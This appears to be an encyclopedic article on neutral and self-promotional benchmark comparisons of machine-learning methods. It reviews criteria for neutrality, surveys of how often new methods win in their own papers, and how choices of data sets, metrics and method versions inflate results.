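# Neutral and self-promotional comparisons of machine-learning methods, and how publication pressure biases benchmarks

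## What makes a comparison of methods neutral

Most papers on machine-learning methods, which are general procedures for learning from data, propose a new method. Such a paper nearly always contains a benchmark comparison, in which its authors, who have a stake in the result, run the new method and a few existing ones on the same data and report which does best. A neutral comparison is a study whose purpose is the comparison itself, by authors who have no stake in any of the methods and know all of them about equally well. Neutrality matters to anyone who picks a method from the literature, because every comparison involves many choices, and people who hope for a particular winner tend to choose in its favour, often without noticing. Statisticians and bioinformaticians developed much of the thinking on this subject, from about 2008 on, and took a good deal of it from the conduct of clinical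 trials.

### Two classifiers on five data sets

A classifier is a method that learns from a data set how to assign classes to new cases. To classify tumours as malignant or benign, for example, it can learn from a table with one row per patient, giving laboratory measurements and the true diagnosis. The nearest-neighbours classifier finds the *k* patients in the table who most resemble the new patient and predicts the most common diagnosis among them. A classification tree divides the patients by a series of yes-or-no questions about their measurements and predicts the most common diagnosis in the group where the new patient lands. Settings that the user chooses before training, such as *k* and the tree's minimum group size, are called hyperparameters.

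To score a classifier, a researcher trains it on part of a data set and counts its mistakes on the rest. Doing this for both classifiers on five data sets might give the following error rates, in per cent (the numbers are invented):

| Data set | Nearest neighbours | Classification tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 9 |
| 2 | 25 | 28 |
| 3 | 18 | 15 |
| 4 | 7 | 11 |
| 5 | 31 | 26 |
| Mean | 18.6 | 17.8 |

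Suppose the tree is the new method and nearest neighbours is the competing method, or baseline. The tree wins on three of the five data sets and has the lower mean. Without data set 5, though, nearest neighbours would have the lower mean, at 15.5 against 15.75 for the tree. A different *k* might also reverse the order, as might a different evaluation criterion, such as the share of malignant tumours that a classifier misses. Data sets, competing methods, settings and evaluation criteria together make up the study design. Five was the median number of data sets in the published comparisons that Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013) surveyed in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, so it is not unusually few.

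The column headings are also ambiguous. Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (2025) point out in *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* that "random forest" (a method that combines many trees) can mean the general procedure, one software package for running it, or that package with one particular hyperparameter value. Sauer (2025), in *Optimistic bias in the evaluation of statistical methods*, uses "method" for the general procedure and "method implementation" for the fully specified version, with its hyperparameters, data preparation and software. Researchers can only score implementations, so the left-hand column of the table reports on nearest neighbours as a particular person set it up.

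### From a label to three criteria

The table doesn't show who that person was. If it was one of the tree's inventors, the table belongs to an introducing paper, which proposes a new method and compares it with existing ones, and its authors had good reason to hope for the right-hand column. Authors seldom admit this in print. Sauer found one case, a 2023 preprint in which Makino and colleagues wrote that they had claimed high performance for their own method for detecting differences in gene activity because "a new method needs to have some merits in order to be accepted". The published version doesn't include this remark.

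Such a stake can affect the result even when researchers are honest. The statistician Bradley Efron, in a 2001 comment quoted by Bartoš and colleagues, thought it easy to "inadvertently cheat", either by choosing favourable examples or by working harder on the exciting new method than on the dull standard one. The resulting error is called optimistic bias, which is the amount by which a reported advantage exceeds the advantage an unbiased study would find. A second problem arises when a literature is made up of papers that introduce new methods. In an example from Bartoš and colleagues, one paper introduces method A, the next introduces B and compares it with A, and a third introduces C and compares it with A under partly different conditions, leaving B out. Even if all the authors were scrupulous, nobody would have compared B with C.

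The word "neutral" entered this discussion casually, when Boulesteix, Strobl and colleagues (2008) described some published comparisons as "so-to-say neutral". Their review, *Evaluating Microarray-based Classifiers*, covers methods for predicting disease from microarray data, which record the activity of thousands of genes in at most a few hundred patients. They tabulated six of these comparisons, using four working criteria. The title had to contain a word such as "comparison" or "evaluation" and name no specific method. The article had to describe its methods precisely, use at least two data sets, and estimate error by cross-validation or a similar scheme of repeated training and testing. Readers can check these criteria from the article alone, but meeting them does not rule out bias. Boulesteix and colleagues warn that results will still tend to favour methods from the authors' own area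 of expertise. Authors know the best available implementation of those methods, but for an unfamiliar method they may settle on hyperparameter values that a specialist would recognise as poor.

Four years later the definition took in the authors as well as the article. Boulesteix and Eugster, in a letter of 2012 titled *A plea for neutral comparison studies in computational sciences*, set out three criteria, and the 2013 paper of nearly the same name, with Lauer as a third author, repeated them and added the survey. (It also softened one sentence. In the letter "most" comparisons in introducing papers are substantially biased; in the paper "many" are.) In outline, a comparison is neutral if

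A. the comparison is the main focus of the article, so that presenting a promising new method is not its primary goal;

B. the authors are reasonably neutral;

C. the authors choose the evaluation criteria, methods and data sets in a rational way.

Criterion A is easy to apply. The paper that introduces the classification tree fails it, however carefully its authors worked. In criterion C, Boulesteix and colleagues call a choice rational if it follows from reasons an outsider could accept. For instance, researchers might admit only methods that at least three applied studies have used, select from those more or less at random, set hyperparameters by standard practice, and look for data sets that represent the field of application. Criterion C seems necessary even for reasonably neutral authors, although Sauer remarks that one can typically expect such choices from them anyway. Boulesteix,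 Wilson and Hapfelmeier (2017), in *Towards evidence-based computational statistics*, reviewed comparisons of existing classifiers on microarray data and found no clear search strategy or inclusion criteria for the data sets. Most of the studies used between 2 and 11 data sets. Authors who favour no method can still use whatever data are at hand, and their results might then not hold on other data.

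### Knowing all the methods equally well

The 2017 paper also extended criterion B to require that the authors, besides having no preference, be "at least as a collective" about equally experienced with each method. The reason is the difference between a method and its implementation. A researcher who has used trees for ten years knows which settings matter and what to do when the program fails, but may run nearest neighbours on the software's default settings. This gives the tree an unintended advantage. Sauer treats expertise as a latent factor, something that shapes the choices in a study without being one of them. Experts can imitate beginners, but not vice versa.

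Because the requirement applies to the group, a team can meet it even if no member would alone. Boulesteix and colleagues give the example of a study that compared two curve-fitting techniques, splines and fractional polynomials, and had experts on both among its authors. For computational biology, Weber, Saelens and colleagues describe two options in *Essential guidelines for computational method benchmarking* (2018). A group can be about equally familiar with all the methods, which reflects how independent researchers typically use them. Or it can involve each method's original authors, so that every method runs under the best conditions, and report which authors declined to take part.

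The first arrangement measures what an ordinary user will get from a method, and the second measures what the method can do at its best. The gap between two methods may differ between the arrangements, since a user's inexperience may hurt one method more than the other. In the second arrangement, if each expert runs only his or her own method, no analysis of the results can separate the quality of the method from the skill of the expert. To separate them, the experts would also have to run the methods they know less well. This is laborious with data sets, but it doesn't raise the ethical doubts that, as Boulesteix and colleagues note, it would raise with surgeons and patients.

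### Degrees of neutrality

The 2013 paper illustrates "reasonably neutral" with an example. An author who published a new method six months ago is likely to be less neutral than one who has often used several of the compared methods in statistical consulting and has studied three of them in earlier articles. The example ranks the two authors but sets no threshold for neutrality. Sauer reads the definition more strictly, as excluding anyone who helped develop any of the compared methods. Readers can apply this stricter rule by checking a publication list. But it would exclude many of the people who know the methods best, which conflicts with the demand for familiarity. It would also admit an author who invented none of the methods but has spent a career on one family of them. Boulesteix and colleagues suspected this kind of specialization in a few of the microarray comparisons, where a team's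 publications might point to a strong background in, say, support vector machines (another kind of classifier), but they conceded that they could not verify it.

Boulesteix and colleagues (2013) call neutrality "a latent unobservable variable", because readers can see what authors have published but not what they hoped to find. As a proxy, their survey recorded whether each comparison appeared in a paper introducing a new method or in one about existing methods only, and they also looked informally through the authors' publication lists. A comparison in a paper that introduces a method is not neutral, but a paper without a new method may still come from researchers who strongly favour one of the methods compared. Sauer doubts that complete neutrality is possible, because researchers usually begin a comparison with some expectation of the result. It therefore makes more sense to ask which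 of two studies is more neutral than to ask whether either is neutral.

Suppose a paper introduces a new method C and compares it with A and B. C's developers have no stake in whether A beats B, so perhaps a reader could ignore C's results and treat the rest as a neutral comparison. Boulesteix and colleagues (2013) considered this idea and were lukewarm. The bias in favour of C has essentially no effect on the comparison between A and B, but the developers spent most of their energy on C, and A and B probably both did worse than they would have in a study devoted to them. This neglect can also distort the comparison between A and B, because a method that needs careful tuning may lose much more from it than one that works well on its default settings. The comparison of A with B is therefore more reliable than the comparison of either with C, but less reliable than a study by people who gave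 both their full attention.

The comparison in a paper that introduces a method is still useful because it shows that the method runs on real data and gives acceptable results. Boulesteix and colleagues (2013) call it extremely important for that purpose. They think the inventors should present a convincing illustration that the method is promising and leave the neutral comparison to other teams. Nießl and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, likewise describe it as an informal comparison rather than a real benchmark study. Weber and colleagues accept that it can be smaller than a neutral comparison, with a few of the best current methods and a simple baseline, provided the design puts none of them at a disadvantage. They add that a new method may have merits that no benchmark would measure, such as allowing an analysis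 that older methods could not perform.

### The parallel with clinical trials

The division of labour between inventors and later, independent teams comes from medicine. The 2012 letter asked whether anyone could imagine clinical journals that published only small early trials of new therapies and never the large later ones. Boulesteix and colleagues worked out the parallel in 2017. Data sets correspond to patients, methods to therapies, the error rate to the clinical endpoint, simulations with artificial data to laboratory and animal studies, and a program that fails to produce a result to a patient who drops out. Researchers can therefore calculate in advance how many data sets they need, as trialists do for patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 percentage points in error rate between two classifiers, a researcher needs 43 data sets if that difference varies between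 data sets with a standard deviation of 7 points.

*Phases of methodological research in biostatistics* (Heinze, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2022) adapts the four phases of drug development to statistical methods. In phase I researchers supply the logic and proofs behind a method. In phase II they try it in a narrow range of settings, and in phase III they test it across a wide range and against alternatives. By the end of phase IV they understand it well enough to know when to prefer it and when not to. One of the paper's two worked examples is Firth's correction, a technique for reducing bias in statistical estimates. Its phase I paper dates from 1993, its phase II paper from 2002, its phase III papers from 2016 and 2017, and its phase IV paper from 2018. Georg Heinze co-wrote the phase II paper, one of the two phase III papers and the phase IV paper. The phases describe how broadly researchers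 have tested a method, not who tested it. Heinze and colleagues ask for neutrality in phase III only "if possible", and otherwise for disclosure of what they call inventor bias.

The 2017 paper suggests a pyramid of evidence in which a result's rank depends on who did the testing, similar to the scales doctors use to grade clinical studies. Systematic reviews of good neutral comparisons are at the top, followed by single neutral comparisons. Next come reviews that pool non-neutral studies but discard the results for each study's preferred method, and then the results for the non-preferred methods in a single non-neutral study, such as A against B in the paper on C. Results for a preferred method in a non-neutral study are at the bottom, level with expert opinion. The pyramid is crude because, taken literally, it ranks a neutral comparison on two data sets above an introducing paper's result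 on fifty.

Data sets differ from patients in several ways. Sick people seek help, so a trialist can draw a reasonably representative sample of them. Nobody keeps a general register of data sets, every way of finding them is selective, and one data set can be split into two. Researchers can also run any number of methods on the same data set without harming it. This allows them to compare all the methods on identical material, but it also makes it easy to try many analyses and report the one with the most welcome result. Methods that need human judgement are more like surgery than a pill, because the result depends on who performs them.

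The largest difference is enforcement. A drug has to pass through its phases under a regulator's supervision, and unpromising candidates drop out on the way. A method needs no licence, so users can adopt it the day the paper introducing it appears, and no authority requires anyone to run the later, independent study.

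## How often new methods win in their own papers and in later ones

In a 2013 survey, Boulesteix and colleagues looked for optimistic bias by counting how often new methods win. They went through the titles of 5,100 articles published from 2010 to 2012 in seven journals in bioinformatics, computational statistics and machine learning, and picked out those on classification. They ended up with 55 articles that compared at least two methods on real data. Of these, 43 introduced a new method and 12 compared only existing ones.

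They sorted the 43 papers that introduced new methods by their stated conclusions, without checking those conclusions against the figures. Some papers concluded that the new method was more accurate in general. Others found it about as accurate as its competitors but with some other advantage, such as speed or better performance in special cases. The rest found it about as accurate and claimed no particular advantage. The three groups were similar in size, with general superiority slightly ahead. None of the 43 papers found the new method worse than the existing ones, whereas 5 of the 12 pure comparisons named no clear winner.

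The two results are not fully comparable. A pure comparison has no new method that could lose, and a paper whose new method only matches the others has no clear winner either. Boulesteix and colleagues also acknowledge that their sorting was subjective. But these caveats do not easily explain why none of the 43 papers introducing a method reported that it failed. A few of 43 attempts to improve on existing methods would be expected to fail, so either none did or the failures were not published.

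Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky (2011), in *The self-assessment trap*, reviewed 57 papers in which researchers assessed their own methods in computational systems biology, which uses data and models to work out how genes and proteins interact. Referees and journals in that field require authors to compare a new method with others, which forces them to be "judge, jury and executioner". The authors' own method was the best in what Norel and colleagues call an unreasonable majority of cases, and they found no paper about a method that was good but not the best. Most authors who reported the best performance had used only one or two metrics. When authors used more than two, most methods were not the best on all of them.

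Norel and colleagues take this last pattern as evidence of selective reporting. They may be right, but some of the pattern would appear without any selection, because coming first on five metrics is harder than coming first on one. A method with an 80% chance of coming first on each metric, independently of the others, has a 33% chance of coming first on all five.

*The self-assessment trap* (2011), a post on the blog Simply Statistics, describes a conference session on short-read alignment, the task of matching short stretches of sequenced DNA to a reference genome. Every speaker showed a table ranking their own program first and an existing program, Bowtie, second. People teased Bowtie's developer for losing every time, but the writer concluded that Bowtie was the best program, since the speakers had a stake in their own programs' rankings but not in whether Bowtie beat the other programs.

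### Why a high win rate is weak evidence

New methods can be expected to win even without bias, because researchers usually develop them to fix a weakness in existing ones and abandon many ideas that don't work. If every paper introducing a method brought a real advance, each method would be the best available when it appeared, and honest authors would win every comparison. Norel and colleagues ask in their paper's subtitle whether we can all be better than average. This is possible when methods arrive one after another and each is compared with the average of those already available.

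The conference session is harder to explain under the honest reading, because the speakers presented their programs at about the same time and only one could have come first on any fixed test. But each program might have been the best on the kind of data its developers had built it for.

For more than ten years, hundreds of authors had claimed that their new classifier for microarray data outperformed the existing ones, and Boulesteix and colleagues thought that something must be going wrong in the comparisons. A long run of real improvements would produce the same claims. Tests by other researchers can distinguish the two explanations, because newer methods should keep beating older ones if the improvements are real.

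### Following the same pair into later papers

*On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) compares how often new methods win in their own papers and in later ones, for one kind of laboratory data. The data come from a chip that measures methylation, a chemical modification of DNA, at about 450,000 sites in the genome. The raw signals need correcting before analysis, and researchers have proposed dozens of methods for this.

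Buchka and colleagues looked for pairs of methods that were compared in the paper introducing the newer one and again later by other teams. They treated a later paper as neutral about a pair if its authors had developed neither method, even if it introduced a third. For each pair, they recorded whether the newer method ranked above the older one in the introducing paper and in every later paper. If the newer method really is better, it should tend to win in both places, so only the difference between the two win rates points to bias.

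They found 27 relevant studies and counted wins in two ways. The first count used each paper's overall ranking. The second used every sub-study within a paper, typically a test of one aspect of the methods. It covered more pairs of methods because it included sub-studies that tested only some of a paper's methods. A tie counts as half a win.

| Unit | Wins of the newer method in introducing papers | Wins of the newer method in later papers | Difference |
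|---|---|---|---|
| Papers (19 pairs) | 18 of 19 (94.7%) | 49.5 of 77 (64.3%) | 30.4 points |
| Sub-studies (28 pairs) | 136.5 of 164 (83.2%) | 408.5 of 667 (61.2%) | 22.0 points |

The newer methods won 18 of the 19 comparisons in the papers that introduced them. At the rate they won in later papers, they would have won about 12, so roughly six of the wins seem to be due to who did the testing.

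Buchka and colleagues recorded only which method ranked higher, not by how much, so their results do not measure the size of the optimistic bias in performance. A new method that wins narrowly in its own paper and loses narrowly later counts the same as one that drops from far ahead to far behind. The same win counts could also arise because authors favoured their method, because they were lucky with their data, or because later users handled the method badly.

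If newer methods were on average no better than older ones, they would win about half of the later comparisons. They won 64.3%, which Buchka and colleagues read as a sign of real progress. A user who knew nothing else about two methods would do well to choose the newer one, though without much confidence. The figure may overstate how good new methods are as a whole, because it includes a pair only if a later team tested both methods. If researchers tend to ignore new methods that have disappointed them, the worst ones are missing from the count.

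In the sub-studies, new methods lost about one test in six in the papers that introduced them, but when results were counted by paper, only one of the 19 ranked below its older competitor. Part of this gap is arithmetic, since a method that wins five tests out of six will nearly always come out ahead overall. But favourable summing-up cannot be the whole explanation, because new methods also did 22 points better in the individual tests when their inventors ran them.

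The exact percentages may not be reliable. Buchka and colleagues meant the study as an illustration, covered a single task, and did not search the literature systematically. The person who extracted the results knew which papers introduced the methods, expected those papers to be optimistic, and had to interpret some unclear graphs partly subjectively. Later teams may have used a different version of a method, combined it with other processing steps, or had ties to its inventors that outsiders could not see. Because the same methods and papers recur in many of the comparisons, Buchka and colleagues could not calculate valid confidence intervals. The 94.7% figure comes from only 19 comparisons, so one more defeat would have lowered it to 89.5%. Still, a gap of 30 points is hard to attribute to these faults.

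### Variants of SMOTE

A much larger count covers methods for data in which one class is rare, but it lacks the pairing. If one bank transaction in a hundred is fraudulent, a classifier can be 99% accurate by never predicting fraud. SMOTE, a technique from 2002, adds artificial fraud cases to the training data. It places each one at a random point on the line between a real fraud case and one of that case's five nearest fraudulent neighbours. Many researchers have since proposed variants that, for example, choose the starting cases differently or delete some artificial cases afterwards.

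Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, examined 76 papers on SMOTE and related methods. Of the 69 that propose a method, 68 present it as the best overall, 27 without exception and 41 with stated exceptions. The remaining study, which had a preregistered protocol, found no advantage over simple alternatives. Because nearly every study claims that its own method is best, the claim doesn't help readers choose between methods. Intharah and colleagues also report that a method that leads in one study ranks below the new proposal in every later study that includes it. This pattern could reflect steady progress, or comparisons that favor whichever method is being proposed.

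Twenty-nine of the papers report separate scores for their own method and for plain SMOTE on each data set. Counting each data set and metric separately gives 1,495 usable comparisons, of which the new method won 1,102, lost 293 and tied 100. Excluding ties, it won 79.0% of the comparisons (95% interval 73.3% to 84.5%). This is close to the 83.2% that Buchka and colleagues found, in a quite different field, for sub-studies in papers introducing new methods.

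The win rate depended on the metric. New methods won 83% of the decided comparisons on AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks rare cases above common ones. They won 62 of 109 on precision, the share of cases flagged as rare that are rare. On specificity, the share of common cases that the classifier doesn't flag, SMOTE won six of seven. New methods did not win more often on data that their authors had modified or generated (75.3%) than on original data (80.1%).

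In the largest independent test, from 2019, Kovács ran 85 SMOTE variants on 104 data sets with four kinds of classifier. Intharah and colleagues report that the best variant for each classifier exceeded plain SMOTE in mean AUC by only 0.003 to 0.009, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A typical variant gained less or nothing. This result is consistent with the 79%, which counts even a lead of 0.001 as a win, but a reader who sees a long column of wins may imagine a much larger benefit. Even in the variants' own papers, the gains were mostly modest. In 17 of the 23 papers with a comparable figure, the median difference from SMOTE was within 0.03 in either direction.

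Intharah and colleagues also ran nine of the simpler variants themselves, on 42 classification tasks. For six of these variants, the original papers contain results that can be compared with the new ones. Where no usable public software existed, AI agents wrote the program from the description in the paper and checked its output against a number reported there.

| Variant | Data sets on which it beat SMOTE in its own paper | Median difference from SMOTE in its own paper | Does the new program reproduce the printed number? |
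|---|---|---|---|
| ADASYN (2008) | 5 of 5 | +0.015 | existing software |
| CGMOS (2016) | 24 of 30 | +0.009 | no |
| SMOM (2017) | 19 of 27 | +0.004 | yes |
| AB-SMOTE (2020) | 2 of 8 | −0.029 | yes |
| RSMOTE (2021) | 21 of 27 | +0.021 | no |
| FW-SMOTE (2022) | 30 of 42 | +0.018 | nearly |

In the new runs, no variant's median difference from SMOTE exceeded 0.002 with either random forests or gradient boosting (another way of combining many trees). This held for AUC and for a related measure that gives more weight to the rare class. None of the differences was statistically significant. The new runs reproduced the RSMOTE paper's values for plain SMOTE and for no resampling, but not for RSMOTE itself. FW-SMOTE's gain appeared only when its settings were chosen by looking at the test data.

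Although the median was near zero, the methods did differ on single tasks. Within a group of related tasks, the AUC of the best and worst of the ten methods (SMOTE and the nine variants) typically differed by 0.017 with random forests. A team that tests a new variant on a handful of data sets therefore has a good chance of finding some on which the variant wins, and a team using other data sets may find that a different variant wins.

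The rerun does not clearly refute the original papers. The table's median differences are for G-mean where a paper reported it. G-mean depends on the threshold a classifier uses to separate the classes, whereas the rerun's main measures do not. Many of the original experiments also used weaker classifiers, which may benefit more from artificial cases. Kovács found that SMOTE itself raised the mean AUC of a support vector machine from 0.857 to 0.900. Two later studies that Intharah and colleagues review, by Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022) and by Sakho and colleagues (2026), found that strong classifiers usually do about as well with no rebalancing, so SMOTE's variants may have little room to improve their results.

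The audit itself also has limitations. Intharah and colleagues chose the 76 papers for their influence, and these include only 52 of the 3,097 eligible records that their own search found. AI agents extracted the data. When other agents repeated the work on a sample without seeing the first results, they agreed on 84.2% of the values, and the disagreements led to 13 corrections and 112 filled blanks. Intharah and colleagues also have a stake in the outcome, since they argue that a new SMOTE variant should no longer count as a contribution in itself. But they set the rule for judging the rerun before they read any results.

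### Win rates in feature selection

The number of competing methods also affects the win rate. In *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation*, Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan (2026) examined 28 studies from 1994 to 2025 on methods that decide which columns of a data table to keep before training a classifier. They defined a paper's win rate as the percentage of its data sets on which its new methods, taken together, beat all the competing methods. They used the highest win rate when a paper had several sets of results. The mean over the 25 papers with a usable figure was 78%, and this mean fell from one period to the next.

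This definition makes winning harder as competitors are added. If a paper compares *k* new methods with *m* competing ones, all equally good, the new ones will together come first on a fraction *k*/(*k* + *m*) of the data sets. The last column of the table applies this formula to the average *k* and *m* for each period, so it is only a rough guide.

| Period | Data sets | Competing methods | New methods | Reported win rate | Win rate if all methods were equal |
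|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–2006 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 100% | 43% |
| 2013–2019 | 6.9 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 75.7% | 34% |
| 2020–2025 | 11.0 | 7.7 | 1.4 | 68.5% | 15% |

The falling win rate is poor evidence that authors have become more even-handed, because beating nearly eight competitors on 68.5% of the data sets is a stronger claim than beating three on 75.7%. Individual papers also tend to have lower win rates when they include more competing methods. No paper with more than four competing methods has a win rate of 100%, and the lowest rate, 33.3%, comes from a paper with eleven competing methods and fifteen data sets.

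Ebiele and colleagues found lower win rates in papers with more data sets. Using more data sets doesn't by itself lower the expected win rate, because each one is another chance to win as well as to lose. They point out that researchers with enough computing power can run a method on many data sets and report only those on which it wins, which is easier if a paper needs just two or three. They also offer an innocent explanation, that the early methods had weak competitors and a mature field is harder to improve on. Older papers tend to have fewer data sets, fewer competing methods and weaker competitors, and 25 papers are too few to separate these effects. In a linear regression, the numbers of data sets, competing methods and new methods together accounted for 33% of the variation in win rates.

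The 78%, like the 79% for SMOTE variants, comes entirely from papers by the methods' inventors. Ebiele and colleagues say that results are more mixed when independent authors test the same methods, but they don't give a win rate from later papers for comparison.

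## Choosing data, metrics and method variants after seeing results

The developers of a new method usually see many more results than they publish. They try the method on data sets that never appear in the paper, score it in several ways, and discard earlier versions of it. If the results influence what they keep, the published comparison will make the method look better than it is. They can keep the data sets, metrics and settings with which the method wins, or revise the method until it wins on the data at hand.

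In the earlier invented table of error rates, the classification tree lost to nearest neighbours by four points on data set 4. If the tree's inventors found a reason to drop that data set, the tree's lead in the mean error rate would grow from 0.8 points to 2, but a reader who learned of the omission could undo the bias by putting the data set back. The inventors could instead keep all five data sets and change how the tree chooses its questions until it won on data set 4 too. The paper would then omit no data set, but part of the tree's success would come from its inventors' knowledge of these five, and only new data would show how large that part is.

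Sauer describes a mechanism common to both, which combines data leakage with selective reporting. Data leakage usually means that information from the test data has influenced a model's training. In a comparison of methods, it means that knowledge of the results, or a good guess about them, has influenced decisions about the study. Selective reporting then hides that influence from the reader.

### The best of several noisy results

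Suppose a researcher compares two equally good methods *n* times, for example on *n* data sets. The differences in favour of the new method vary independently around zero, and *F*(*x*) is the probability that a single difference is at most *x*. The largest difference is at most *x* only if all *n* of them are, which has probability *F*(*x*)ⁿ. The expected value of the largest difference is therefore

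E[max] = ∫ *x* d[*F*(*x*)ⁿ].

With one comparison this is the ordinary mean, which is zero. It grows with *n*, because another comparison can raise the maximum but never lower it. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the expected maximum is their standard deviation multiplied by a factor that depends only on *n*:

| Comparisons (*n*) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
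| Factor | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

Going from one comparison to ten adds more bias than going from ten to a hundred, so a researcher can get a misleading result without a long search.

Authors rarely report only one data set, but reporting the best few has much the same effect as reporting only the best. Suppose a new method and its competitor are equally good on average, and the difference between them varies across data sets with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If a researcher tries ten data sets and reports the three most favorable, the expected differences are about 3.1, 2.0 and 1.3 points, so the new method appears to be 2.1 points better. The paper will probably also show three wins out of three, since the new method wins on at least three of the ten data sets in about 95% of such experiments. Boulesteix and colleagues assumed a standard deviation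 of 7 points when they calculated how many data sets a comparison needs. With that figure, the apparent gain would be 7.5 points.

Whether a second team could expose such a gain depends on where the variation comes from. Some of it reflects real differences between data sets, because trees suit some and nearest neighbours suit others. A second team that reran the program on the same three data sets would find the same 2.1 points. The numbers would be correct, but the conclusion about data sets in general would be wrong. Other variation comes from chance within a run, such as how the program splits the data into training and test cases. That depends on the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. Researchers can rerun a program with different seeds until they find a lucky one, and Sauer cites two demonstrations of this. With a new seed, the gain would probably shrink or vanish.

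Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, measured the effect of choosing a classifier after seeing the results. They ran 124 classifier variants on microarray data from cancer studies and picked the one with the lowest error rate. In some runs, they first shuffled the diagnoses randomly so that nothing could be learned from the data. The median lowest error rate in these runs was 31% for colon cancer data and 41% for prostate cancer data, whereas always predicting the more common class would have given about 35% and 49%. A researcher who reported only the best of the 124 results would thus have seemed to find some signal in both shuffled data sets.

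Classifier variants make many of the same mistakes, so trying 124 of them is like trying a much smaller number of unrelated ones. If the 124 results were independent, the formula would predict an even larger effect.

### Fitting the study design to the method

Selection of this kind does more harm with small data sets, because their results are noisier. Yousefi and colleagues (2010), in *Reporting bias when using real data sets to analyze classification performance*, studied the problem for new classifiers tested on microarray data with few patients. In their simulations, reporting only the best or second-best data set generally produced a bias larger than what researchers would consider an important difference between classifiers.

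Authors can also drop individual cases from a data set. *On evaluation metrics for medical applications of artificial intelligence* criticises a study by Byrne and colleagues of a system that classifies polyps in videos of the bowel. The study left out cases in which the system's confidence was too low, and also videos on which it did badly. A doctor might reasonably want a system that abstains when its confidence is low, but accuracy on the remaining videos measures performance on a narrower task, so comparing it with another system's accuracy on all videos would be misleading.

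Few researchers would try every possible design and publish the best one. In *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, Nießl (who now publishes as Sauer) and colleagues therefore asked how far a few ordinary decisions can move a ranking. They took the results of an existing comparison of 13 methods for predicting how long cancer patients survive, based on 18 data sets, and reanalysed them in every combination of these options:

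| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Data sets | All 18, or only those above or below the median in one of four respects, such as number of patients | 9 |
| Metric | Integrated Brier score or C-index | 2 |
| Treatment of failed runs | Four rules for filling in the missing scores | 4 |
| Overall ranking | By mean score, median score, mean rank or number of first places | 4 |

This gives 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 designs, each of which a researcher could defend. Eight of the 13 methods ranked first in at least one design, and four more ranked second. The remaining method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, ranked third in some designs even though it predicts the same survival curve for every patient. Ten of the 13 methods ranked last or joint last in at least one design.

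To imitate a researcher who adjusts a study along the way, Nießl and colleagues started from the original design and changed one choice at a time to favour a particular method. They started with the choices that seem least important, changing the treatment of failed runs, then the overall ranking, the metric and finally the data sets. Eight of the 13 methods reached their best rank from any of the 288 designs, and three others came within one place of it. Only two methods needed more than two changes.

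The choice of how to handle failed runs can look innocent. When a program crashes or finds no solution for part of a data set, the researcher can fill the gap with the method's average from its successful runs or with the score of a random guess. The first rule favors unreliable methods, the second penalizes them heavily, and many authors don't report which one they used. In this study, however, the handling of failed runs affected the rankings least, while the metric and the data sets affected them most. Rankings based on all 18 data sets fell between the extremes from smaller groups of data sets.

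Some methods still ranked high more consistently than others. A simple reference model that used only clinical information, without any genetic data, came first or second in about half of the designs. Some other methods ranked high in only a few designs, so anyone wanting to promote them would have had to search harder for a favourable one. Ranks also exaggerate instability when methods perform about equally well, because a tiny change in the scores can move a method several places. The study shows that ranking first is weak evidence by itself, particularly if readers cannot tell when the authors chose the design.

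Changing the metric can also change the research question. The C-index measures only whether a method ranks patients correctly by risk, whereas the integrated Brier score also measures whether the predicted probabilities are right. Either may be the better choice, depending on what a doctor needs. Sauer counts the research question among the researcher degrees of freedom, the defensible choices that can change a result. If a method wins only on data sets with few patients, its developers can drop the other data sets and present it as a method for small samples. The method may really be better on small samples, but the data sets that suggested this cannot also confirm it.

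Simulations leave even more room for such choices, because the researchers write the program that generates the data. Pawel, Kook and Reeve demonstrated this in 2024 with a prediction method they invented for the purpose and expected to be no better than existing ones. They first compared it with established methods according to a preregistered plan. Then they departed from the plan in ways that readers of an ordinary paper could not detect, and the method appeared superior. Sauer lists the choices they exploited, including the simulated conditions, the hyperparameters, the selection of competing methods and the research question.

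A simulation can favour a method even if researchers fix the design before seeing any results. If they generate data that satisfy the method's assumptions, they can be fairly sure it will perform well. Sauer also counts this as data leakage, because knowledge of which choice will favour the method has shaped the study. One remedy is to generate a separate dataset to suit each method, so that all of them get the same advantage.

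### Fitting the method to the study design

The best-of-*n* formula also applies to versions of a method. In the earlier example, the difference between two methods had a standard deviation of 2 points across data sets, so its mean over ten data sets has a standard error of about 0.63 points. If a developer tries 20 versions, all exactly as good as the competing method and with independent errors, the best version's mean lead over the ten data sets will be about 1.2 points (1.87 × 0.63).

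However, the effect is smaller because versions of one method resemble each other. If each pair of versions has correlation *r*, the expected maximum shrinks by a factor of √(1 − *r*). With a correlation of 0.8, the false lead falls to about half a point. This is much less than the 2.1 points from reporting the best three data sets, but it is harder to notice because the authors can report every data set they used. With a hundred data sets instead of ten, the false lead would be less than a third as large.

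In practice some versions are better than others, and a developer who compares 20 of them will often find a real improvement. The gain on the development data is then partly real and partly luck, and the developer cannot tell from those data how much of it is real.

Jelizarow and colleagues showed in 2010 how a developer could present a disappointing method as a success. Their new classifier for microarray data built on linear discriminant analysis, a standard technique that relies on estimates of how the genes vary together. They tried to improve these estimates with existing knowledge about which genes work together. The classifier's error rates were no better than those of its competitors, but it looked superior once they optimised the choice of data sets, settings and competing methods, and the details of the classifier itself. They considered optimising the classifier's details the most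 important source of bias. One detail they could exploit was the rule for selecting which genes the classifier uses, a step that many papers treat as mere data preparation.

In 2023, Ullmann and colleagues similarly made a published clustering algorithm called Rock look better than it was by choosing favourable data sets, parameter values and competing algorithms. Clustering algorithms divide cases into groups without being told the right answer for any of them. This leaves plenty of room for such choices, because researchers often disagree about which grouping of the same data is correct.

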